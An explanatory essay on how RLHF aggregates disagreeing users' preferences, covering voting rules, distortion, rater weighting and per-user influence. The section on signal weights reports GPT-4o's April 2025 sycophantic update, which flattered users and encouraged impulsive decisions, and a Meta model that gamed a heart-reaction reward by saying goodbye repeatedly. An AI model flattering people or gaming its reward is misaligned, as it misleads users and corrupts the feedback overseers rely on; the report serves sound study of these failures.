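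If the ferry is taken out of the comparisons, the tunnel beats the ring road by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward. The winner changes even though no driver had the ferry as a first choice and no driver's preferences changed. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give the same example with five people and three colours, and call the result counterintuitive.

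The result can change even if the ferry is only drawn less often, not removed. Let $q_C$ be the ferry's share of the responses drawn for comparison. If we count a route drawn against itself as a tie, the ring road's Borda score minus the tunnel's is $0.5\,q_C - 0.1$. So if the ferry makes up more than a fifth of the draws, the ring road wins, and if it makes up less, the tunnel wins.

In a real product, the drivers don't control that share, which depends on the responses the current model tends to write and the pairs the company shows. The same problem affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its ranking depends on which models are compared with each other, and that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that people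 have a reason to misreport their preferences under the Borda rule.

The ring road may still be the right answer, since it is no driver's last choice, while the tunnel is the last choice of 40. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, which tends to select compromises and push down polarising responses. The traditional complaint is that it rewards blandness. The ring road is the better recommendation if the 60 barely prefer the tunnel and the 40 are terrified of it, but the worse one if it adds an hour to the 60's journeys and the 40 only find tunnels a little gloomy. The drivers' comparisons are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

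### A small gap in reward can become a large gap in behaviour

The ring road leads the tunnel by only 0.305 points, but preference tuning can make the model recommend the ring road almost every time. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength $\tau$, tuning multiplies the odds of the ring road against the tunnel by $e^{0.305/\tau}$. The table shows how often the tuned model recommends each route if the starting model recommends all available routes equally often.

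| Penalty $\tau$ | Ferry included: tunnel / ring road / ferry | Ferry left out: tunnel / ring road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% / 51% / 11% | 60% / 40% |
| 0.25 | 23% / 77% / under 1% | 84% / 16% |
| 0.1 | 5% / 95% / under 1% | 98% / 2% |

With $\tau = 1$ and no ferry, the model happens to recommend the two routes in the same proportions as drivers prefer them. A weaker penalty makes the recommendations much more lopsided than the drivers' preferences. At $\tau = 0.1$, the model recommends either the ring road to 95% of drivers or the tunnel to 98%, depending on whether the ferry was among the comparisons.

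Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse, and it is separate from the choice of voting rule. A developer could fix the ranking and still end up with a model that gives everybody the winning answer. A strong penalty could preserve some variety even under a questionable ranking, but it would also preserve any faults the starting model had.

### Near-duplicates count as extra candidates

A language model can express one answer in many ways, and the Borda result can depend on how many of these versions are compared. Suppose the model writes three more versions of the tunnel route that differ only in wording. Four of the six responses now recommend the tunnel, and the ferry's share has fallen from a third to a sixth. That is below the one-fifth threshold, so the tunnel wins. Extra wordings of the ferry route would instead increase the ring road's lead.

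Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, proved that standard reward learning is not robust to near-duplicates. They propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded region share that region's weight, so adding another paraphrase barely changes the result. This works if people's preferences vary smoothly across the space. However, someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two responses. A measure based on wording would place "Take the tunnel" close to "take the tunnel unless you're driving a lorry", even though a lorry driver needs the longer version.

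### Taking a majority vote first

Developers often collect several judgements of the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's verdict, assuming that the minority made a mistake. Fitting a reward model to these verdicts changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The tunnel wins two contests, the ring road one and the ferry none, so the tunnel ranks first. How often the ferry appears no longer affects the ranking, as long as every pair gets a verdict.

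The drawback is that all margins disappear. The 60–40 result enters training as 100–0, and so would a 51–49 result. The 40 drivers who put the tunnel last have no effect on its position.

Papers disagree about which rule describes RLHF, partly because they start from different data. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) likens reward-based methods in general to picking Copeland winners. That fits when the data are majority verdicts, but when they are raw comparisons, these methods pick the Borda winner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. That result can't hold for every population. If a great many drivers like these each judge one randomly drawn pair, each comparison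 has only one labeller, and the ring road still wins.

If products that learn from everyday use rely on comparisons, they are probably closer to Borda. Two users rarely see the same pair of responses to the same prompt, so there are usually too few judgements of any one pair to take a vote.

### When the group's preferences go round in a circle

Majority preferences don't always produce a winner. A third of drivers might rank three routes tunnel, ring road, ferry; another third ring road, ferry, tunnel; and the last third ferry, tunnel, ring road. Two-thirds then prefer the tunnel to the ring road, two-thirds prefer the ring road to the ferry, and two-thirds prefer the ferry to the tunnel. Every route loses to another by a majority, even though each driver's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician.

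Dong, Yu and Poupart use these same proportions to show why no reward model can fit such a group. To predict a two-thirds preference, the Bradley-Terry formula requires a score gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the circle would then have to add up to about 2.08, but the gaps between scores always add up to zero when we return to the starting point. The best-fitting reward model gives all three routes the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, as it would if the drivers had no preference.

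A better network doesn't solve this problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as if they were the same, and it shrinks as the model represents responses in more detail. The other comes from preferences that no single score can represent, and it tends to grow, because the added detail reveals more cycles, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, including joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

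Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores altogether. It trains a model of pairwise preferences, which predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another, and then sets up a game between two language models. Each model writes a response, and the one whose response people are predicted to prefer wins the round. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that does best against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

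$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

In practice, the language model plays against versions of itself, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the solution wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. For the original 100 drivers, it always recommends the tunnel, because the tunnel beats every other route head to head. For the three equal groups, it recommends each route a third of the time, because an opponent could beat any fixed recommendation two-thirds of the time.

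A solution of this kind always exists, whereas the Copeland rule often ends in a tie, as Swamy and colleagues point out. Exact copies of a response don't change the result, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. One drawback of randomising is that two drivers who ask the same question may get different routes for no reason either can see.

### How much welfare can be lost?

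Since comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, a system can fit them accurately and still choose badly. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss as distortion. They assume that each user $i$ gets utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 from each response $y$, and average this over all users. Distortion is the average utility of the best possible model divided by that of the model that training produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 3 means that, for some population, users get on average only a third of the utility they could have had.

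In this analysis, each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry formula, so user $i$ prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i(y)-u_i(z)))$, where $\beta$ sets how decisively people choose. With $\beta = 5$, a user picks a perfect response (utility 1) over a worthless one (utility 0) 99.3% of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.1, the user picks the better response 62% of the time.

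This curve loses information about how strongly people prefer a response, because a tenfold increase in the utility difference only raises the probability of choosing the better response from 62% to 99.3%. Suppose that 20 users in 100 drive lorries. A route that avoids low bridges has utility 1 for them, and every ordinary route has utility 0. For the other 80, the lorry route has utility 0 and any ordinary route has utility 0.1. When people compare the lorry route with an ordinary one, the lorry drivers nearly always pick it, and the others pick it 38% of the time because their preference is weak. Overall, it wins 50% of the time. The ordinary routes also split evenly against each other, so the totals make all the routes look equally good, even though the lorry route has an average utility of 0.20 and each ordinary route has 0.08.

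If there are many ordinary routes, a method that sees only the totals has no way to find the lorry route except by luck, and it loses a factor of about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that if each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when the number of possible responses is large. This is 2.53 for $\beta = 5$ and close to $\beta/2$ for larger values. Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, so in the worst case nothing does better. Standard preference tuning does worse, and how much worse depends on whether training has to keep the model close to its starting point.

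| | Standard preference tuning | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model free to move anywhere | At least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large; at most the square of the formula above (6.4 for $\beta = 5$) | The formula above (2.53 for $\beta = 5$) |
| Model must stay near its starting point | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$; no upper limit if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently | The formula above |

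The figures for standard tuning cover both RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which are equivalent in this analysis. They assume an unlimited number of comparisons and a model that can choose its best behaviour separately for every prompt. When the model has to stay near its starting point, the benchmark is the best model under the same limit. The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any user utilities, any method the company uses to pick the pairs, and any limit on how far the model may move.

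The exponential loss needs an unusual arrangement. Take three responses, X, Y and Z, with $\beta = 5$. For 97 users in 100, Z has utility 1, X has 0.2 and Y has 0. For the other three, Y has utility 1 and X and Z have 0. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve Z. Both X and Y almost always lose to Z, but Y wins 3.6% of the time, because three users prefer it, and X wins only 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although 97 users get more from X and it would win about 71% of direct comparisons between the two. This does little harm if the model can give everyone Z. But if the starting model almost never writes Z and the penalty keeps Z rare, tuning can only shift probability between X and Y, and it shifts it toward Y. Average utility is then 0.03, when X would have given about 0.19, more than six times as much. This factor grows quickly as $\beta$ rises.

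Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that the problem is this mismatch, not RLHF itself. If the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's own output, and training caps extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. The loss grows with the size of the mismatch, but the paper's plain-language summary describes it as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Haghtalab worked on both papers, and their results are compatible because Gölz and colleagues had left open what happens without a mismatch.

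The matched case is easier to reach in live learning than with a stored dataset, because users react to responses that the current model wrote. Cursor's five-hour loop, for example, keeps the model being trained close to the one that wrote the responses, though it trains on rewards from users' behaviour and not on comparisons. A company that reuses comparisons collected from older or rival models is more likely to face a mismatch.

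All these bounds are for a worst-case population of users. Neither paper shows that users of a real chatbot lose half or five-sixths of the possible benefit, and the loss could be close to nothing where people mostly agree. But collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the bounds hold even with an unlimited supply.

### Asking for more than one comparison

Other kinds of data can reveal things about users' preferences that more comparisons can't. If the system knows which comparisons came from the same person, it can detect that a fifth of users choose the lorry route almost every time while the rest are nearly indifferent. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what types of user there are and how common each type is. Asking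 people to pick the best of three responses can also reveal much more than asking them to choose between two. The time someone takes to choose also gives some indication of how much they care.

Numerical ratings are another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to people's utilities by ordinary least squares gives the average utility of each response, even when users disagree and the model has no information about who they are. If drivers reported their utilities accurately, the lorry route would score 0.20 and the others 0.08, and the problem would disappear. In practice, two people who value a response equally may rate it 7 and 9 out of 10, and someone who gives extreme ratings shifts the average more than someone who doesn't. This is one reason developers came to prefer comparisons.

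Average utility may also be the wrong target. A response that gives everybody 2 units of benefit has the same average as one that gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. Anyone who cares about equality would choose the first response, and so would a rule that multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to apply such a rule, because a population that is indifferent between two responses and one that is strongly and evenly divided both produce a 50–50 split.

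## How much does each user's contribution count?

The Borda result assumes that a random member of the population judges each pair of responses. In practice, people decide whether and how often to rate responses, so one person's preferences may enter the training data a hundred times and another's never. An operator can leave this imbalance alone or correct it by weighting contributions differently.

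### Four meanings of "equal"

Suppose user $i$ has made $n_i$ comparisons, which form the set $C_i$. A weighted version of the reward model's loss is

$$L(r) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{n_i} \sum_{c \in C_i} \ell_c(r)$$

Here $\ell_c(r)$ is the loss on one comparison, as in the previous section, and $w_i$ is the user's total weight, which she spreads evenly over her comparisons. There are at least four ways to treat people equally:

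- **Each rating counts equally:** $w_i = n_i$. Standard training does this, because the two $n_i$ cancel.
- **Each user counts equally:** $w_i = 1$.
- **Each group counts equally:** $w_i = 1/m_g$, where $m_g$ is the number of contributors in the user's group.
- **Each group counts in proportion to its share of the population:** $w_i = s_g/m_g$, where $s_g$ is that share.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses an objective of this form and calls the division by $n_i$ "one person, one voice". It bases $w_i$ on each rater's chance of being selected in a hypothetical lottery for a representative panel, like those used to pick citizens' assemblies. Raters from groups that are underrepresented among the contributors are more likely to be selected, so they get more weight. Running an actual lottery would mean discarding the comparisons of everyone who wasn't selected.

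To see how much the choice matters, suppose 1,000 people rate routes. Of these, 990 give one rating each and the other 10 give 99 each, so 1% of users supply half the 1,980 ratings. The effective number of users is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2} = \frac{1980^2}{990 \times 1^2 + 10 \times 99^2} \approx 40$$

If each user's ratings all express the same view, the average of these 1,980 ratings is about as noisy as a poll of 40 people. On an evenly split question, such a poll has a typical error of 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a poll of 1,000. If the operator counts at most five ratings from each user, which is also a defence against poisoning, 1,040 ratings remain, and their average is about as noisy as a poll of 872 people.

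Suppose that 50 of the people who gave one rating drive lorries, and that the ten heavy raters all drive cars. Lorry drivers are 5% of the raters but 20% of the service's users. For the other rules, the effective number comes from the same formula with $w_i$ in place of $n_i$.

| Rule | Weight of the 10 heavy raters | Weight of the 50 lorry drivers | Effective number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rating equal | 50% | 2.5% | 40 |
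| At most five ratings per user | 4.8% | 4.8% | 872 |
| Each user equal | 1% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Each group equal | 0.5% | 50% | 190 |
| Each group by population share | 0.8% | 20% | 679 |

Matching the population gives each lorry driver almost five times as much weight as a car driver. It also makes the result noisier, because the result depends more on 50 people. If each group gets equal weight instead, the result depends on how the operator defines the groups. Splitting the car drivers into petrol and electric would cut the lorry drivers' weight from a half to a third, even if nobody's preferences had changed. Some methods go further and train the model to do better for whichever group it serves worst.

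The weighting rule can also reverse a result. Suppose 990 people give one rating each and ten heavy raters give 99 each. If 60% of the first group prefer the tunnel and all ten heavy raters prefer the ring road, the tunnel has 59% support when each user counts equally, but only 30% when each rating does. Equal weight for each user isn't always better, though. If the question is whether a bridge is open, and the heavy raters are careful people who keep checking, a cap of five reports per user discards 940 useful ones.

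### How uneven are contributions in practice?

Public figures on ratings per user are hard to find for chatbots, but there are good ones for Community Notes. In that system, volunteers on X rate fact-checking notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes to show. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of raters supply 23.1% of the ratings and the most active 10% supply 61.5%. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that 20% of users account for roughly 80% of ratings.

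The figures from *Two Fault Lines* imply an upper limit on the effective number of raters. Even if people within each band (the top 1%, the next 9% and the remaining 90%) rated equally often, the effective number would be only 14% of the actual number. Any unevenness within the bands makes it smaller. A chatbot's pool may be less lopsided, because rating political fact-checks probably attracts more enthusiasts than rating a chatbot's recipes.

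The imbalance also does little harm if heavy raters want the same things as everyone else. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one set of averages twice, once weighting each pair of responses equally and once weighting each annotator equally, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. That check covered only 44 cases, but it shows that an operator can measure whether the choice of weighting matters.

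### People with little or no weight

All four rules divide weight among people who contribute, but most users may contribute nothing. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, they sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, in about 120 conversations. So at least two-thirds of the developers never rated anything, even though the sample included only people who had made more than ten requests.

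*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a Love reaction, a heart that users can add to a response. These reactions are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI. Training on them therefore gives more influence to people who chat for company than to people who want help with a spreadsheet.

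Feedback rates can be much higher when people come to try out a system. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that during the 2022 deployment of BlenderBot, a Meta research chatbot, 31% of users who had agreed to share their data gave at least one thumbs up or down. The researchers classed over a quarter of the conversations as adversarial.

People who rate responses also differ from people who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could. The sample was not representative and leaned towards young men. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of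 Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, warns that people may mostly rate responses that were unusually helpful or unusually bad.

More people give implicit feedback. Nam and colleagues' software detected a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of the developers' messages, though its labels matched human judgement only 75% of the time. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 454 of 1,000 conversations from one public dataset and 485 of 1,000 from another, counting only conversations with more than one turn. In the first dataset, conversations containing feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for all conversations. Someone who argues for half an hour therefore contributes much more than someone who gets a good answer at once and leaves without reacting.

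A user's contract can also keep her out of the pool. The table summarises the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying help pages, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

| Product | Personal accounts | If a user who has turned training off rates a response | Work accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out, which covers only new ones | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | OpenAI does not train on them unless the organisation opts in |
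| Gemini | Google may train on chats if the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Different terms may apply |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on chats if the user allows it | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation and keeps it for up to five years | Separate commercial terms apply |

All three companies make an exception for feedback, so someone who opts out contributes only the conversations she chooses to rate. The default setting also matters, because many people never change it. Anthropic describes training as something users choose to allow, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same terms as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The new terms took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

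Privacy protection can make it harder to weight users equally. Anthropic detaches feedback from the user's ID before using it. Unless an operator keeps some record of which ratings came from the same person, it can't limit how many ratings each person contributes or give each person equal weight.

The pool of contributors to a coding tool can change just as abruptly. From 24 April 2026, GitHub trains on data from people using the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Business and Enterprise users are excluded. Over the previous year, GitHub had trained on interactions from Microsoft employees, whose habits may not resemble a student's. Programmers at a bank with a business account use a model trained partly on other people's coding, but their own use of that account doesn't contribute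 to training.

Even a personal user who rates every response may have little effect on some parts of training. According to Lambert, professional workers produce the preference datasets for the most popular language models. The companies don't publish how much weight they give those workers' preferences relative to users' preferences.

### Giving each opinion its share

Even if each user counts equally, a model may almost never give the responses that a large minority prefers, a problem called preference collapse. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, in which the model gives each response about as often as people rank it first.

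Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal how many users have each favourite response, so a system that learns from them can't always match the results of picking a user at random and giving that user's favourite. Suppose half of drivers rank three routes in the order tunnel, ring road, ferry, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of routes then splits 50–50. The same would happen if drivers were spread evenly over all six possible rankings. But the ring road is nobody's favourite in the first population, while a third of drivers rank it first in the second.

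What the comparisons do provide is an upper limit. People who rank the tunnel first will choose it over any other route, so their share can't be larger than the tunnel's worst result in a head-to-head contest. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u_k$ for response $k$ and set the model's probabilities in proportion to it:

$$u_k = \min_{j \neq k} P(k \text{ preferred to } j), \qquad \pi(k) = \frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

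For the 100 drivers in the previous section, the tunnel's worst result is 60%, the ring road's is 40% and the ferry's is zero. The model therefore recommends the tunnel 60% of the time and the ring road 40%, which matches the drivers' first choices. Standard training with a weak penalty would nearly always recommend the ring road, while Nash learning would nearly always recommend the tunnel.

The method does less well when every pair splits 50–50. All three limits are then 50%, so the model recommends each route a third of the time. If the drivers are two equal groups with opposite preferences, each group gets its favourite route a third of the time, although its proportional share is half. In general, each group gets at least a fraction $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share, and here that fraction is two-thirds. The operator can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing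 who belongs to which group.

Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share, where $M$ is the number of possible responses. They also prove that a group making up a share $w$ of the population can't push its favourite above $(w+1)/2$ by misreporting its preferences, so a 10% group can't get above 55%.

These guarantees assume that everyone has a strict ranking of all the responses and that the comparisons accurately represent the population. The method can't account for the preferences of people who never rate. If the operator counts each rating equally, our ten heavy raters also count as half the population.

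Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard reward learning and Nash learning chose films that beat a randomly picked one 78% and 77% of the time, but both gave no weight to at least one film that some people ranked first. The proportional method's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, but every group got at least 49% of its share. The results were weaker with a small language model choosing among ten colours, where the worst-served group got about 9% of its share, compared with zero under direct preference optimisation. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 to simulate preferences about writing style, the worst-served group got 50% of its share under the proportional method and 38% under direct preference optimisation, and the win rates were almost the same.

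Proportional responses also don't give each person what she wants. The model doesn't know who is asking, so of every 100 requests from our original drivers, about 24 would come from someone who hates tunnels and gets the tunnel anyway. Population-proportional alignment counts only first choices, so it can't favour the ring road as a compromise.

### Giving more weight to better judges

Some ratings come from people who clicked without reading. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a method that estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices between pairs of responses, then filters the training data accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes other methods that look for expertise and send each comparison to the people whose judgement should be most informative for training the reward model.

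When a question has a right answer, there is a good mathematical case for unequal weights. If people make independent errors and a given person is right with probability $p$, the best weight for her vote is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who guesses at random gets zero. One person who is right 90% of the time should therefore outweigh five people who disagree with her and are each right 60% of the time.

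The operator still has to find out what $p$ is. Someone can check a driver's report that a bridge is closed, but if she says she dislikes tunnels, the only test available may be whether other people agree with her, which can be badly misleading. Among the 100 drivers, the 40 who put the tunnel last agree with the majority on only one of the three pairs of routes. If the system used this rate of agreement as $p$, they would have a $p$ of one-third and a weight of −0.69, so their votes against the tunnel would count as evidence for it. A sensible operator would set negative weights to zero, but that would still exclude 40% of the drivers because their preferences differ from the majority's.

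An expert panel avoids this circularity, but whoever chooses the panel must decide in advance whose judgement is good. Han and colleagues object that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. A reasonable compromise is to weight people by subject. For example, a system could give extra weight to a lorry driver's reports about low bridges but not to her taste in scenery. Somebody still has to decide which questions are matters of fact, and who should decide is part of the larger dispute over shared models.

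### When the wrong signal gets too much weight

An operator also has to decide how much each kind of signal counts. A developer might have one reward for correctness, one for safety and one that predicts whether users will click thumbs up. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$R(y) = \lambda_1 R_1(y) + \lambda_2 R_2(y) + \dots$$

Changing a weight $\lambda$ can alter the model for everybody, even if the operator treats individual users fairly. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, went wrong in this way after OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

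The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI says it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and also names changes to memory and the use of fresher data as possible contributors, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

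Changes that are harmless separately can add up to a bad result. Suppose the existing reward scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering response by 0.6 points. The honest response still leads by 0.4 with either signal alone, but trails by 0.2 with both. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, so we can't tell how close this example is to what happened.

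OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence because OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

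By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

No single user dominated the model, either overall or on a single narrow subject. Capping ratings or weighting users equally probably would not have prevented the failure, because it came from a liking for agreement that many people share.

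Han and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of weight at Meta. They trained three otherwise identical models, giving a reward that predicted Love reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared the models on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
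|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users who leave a heart often do so at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Hearts were rare, and even the 28% increase only raised their rate from 0.1% of messages to about 0.13%. The researchers had made responses with hearts 10% of the reward model's training examples, so each one counted about 110 times as much, relative to a response without a heart, as it would have in ordinary traffic.

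After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it relied too much on short-term feedback and would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised a choice of default personalities, because no single default could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

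## Can one user sway the shared model in principle?

A weighting rule sets how much a user's contributions count in the training formula, but not how much they end up changing the model. To measure that, an operator could train the model twice, once with her contributions and once without them. The difference is her influence. If $D$ is everyone's data, $D_i$ is the part from user $i$, and $f$ is something we can measure about a trained model, such as how often it recommends the tunnel, then

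$$\text{influence of user } i = f(\text{model trained on } D) - f(\text{model trained on } D \text{ without } D_i)$$

How much one user can sway the model depends on the choice of $f$. A user who has almost no influence on the model's general manner can still greatly influence its responses about one bridge.

People who worry that one user could dominate a model can mean different things. In the most extreme case, the model follows her preferences on every subject, whatever other people want. More plausibly, she dominates one narrow subject, so that everyone who asks about a particular ferry gets the response she prefers, while the rest of the model is unchanged. Or she may just have more influence than her share of the data, for example by supplying 0.1% of the ratings and moving a result by 1%. That isn't domination, since other people may still decide the outcome.

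A guarantee that no user can dictate everything may still allow one user a disproportionate effect. Under the proportional method of Kim and colleagues, for instance, one user in 1,000 can't push her favourite response above 50.05% by misreporting, but this limit doesn't guarantee that her effect stays near 0.1%.

### Estimating influence without a million training runs

Measuring every user's influence directly would take one extra training run per user, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as typically infeasible. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. One user's effect could easily be smaller than that difference.

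Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from a single trained model. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the estimate is

$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The last term is the direction in which the training example pushes the weights. $H$ describes how sharply the loss on all the data rises as the weights move, so its inverse shows how far the push moves them once the rest of the data is taken into account. The first term converts that movement into a change on the test example. For a language model, $H$ is far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations.

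The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction, and large networks rarely satisfy this. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained pairs of small language models, one with and one without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. They also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several recent studies have found only a weak match between influence estimates and the actual effect of removing or reweighting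 data in a large language model.

Estimating the combined influence of all of a user's ratings is even harder, because the ratings reinforce one another. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of examples, even in logistic regression. This finding applies to a Bradley-Terry reward built from fixed features, which is a logistic regression. Their rescaled version predicts the effects of removal more accurately on a range of real datasets.

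The ordinary influence formula can be very inaccurate for exactly the users an operator would most like to find. Suppose a lorry driver is the only person who has ever compared two routes to a quarry, and she prefers the north road to the south road in 180 of 200 comparisons. Suppose training also penalises large scores by adding half the square of the score gap to the loss. The fitted gap is then 2.09 in favour of the north road, and without her ratings it would be zero. But the formula predicts that removing all 200 ratings together would reduce the gap only to 1.99. It extrapolates from small changes around the current fit, where removing any one rating has little effect because 199 others remain.

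A Shapley value accounts for redundancy by averaging the change a user makes over every order in which people could have joined the pool. If two drivers both report that a bridge has closed, removing either report changes nothing, so the with-and-without measure gives each driver zero. But the first report to arrive does change the system, and each driver comes first in half of the possible orders, so each driver's Shapley value is half the effect. The calculation needs repeated retraining, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls infeasible even for moderately sized models.

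A partial alternative is to train models on random subsets of the data and look for patterns in the results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes one such test, which checks whether an attribution method can predict the outputs of the retrained models. For a large shared model, an operator should probably check an influence estimate by retraining without the user's data before relying on it.

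### The one-in-n argument

The usual argument that one user can't matter is arithmetic. If $n$ users each give a score between 0 and 10, changing one score moves the average by at most $10/n$, which is 0.00001 for a million users. One vote changes a vote share by at most $1/n$. If one of our 100 drivers switches from the tunnel to the ring road, the split goes from 60–40 to 59–41, and the tunnel keeps its majority.

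Lying doesn't help much either, at least for someone acting alone. Under the Borda rule, which standard reward modelling approximates, the ring road beats the tunnel. The tunnel's 60 supporters could change this by pretending to prefer the ferry to the ring road, which would lower the ring road's Borda score, but at least 21 of them would have to lie.

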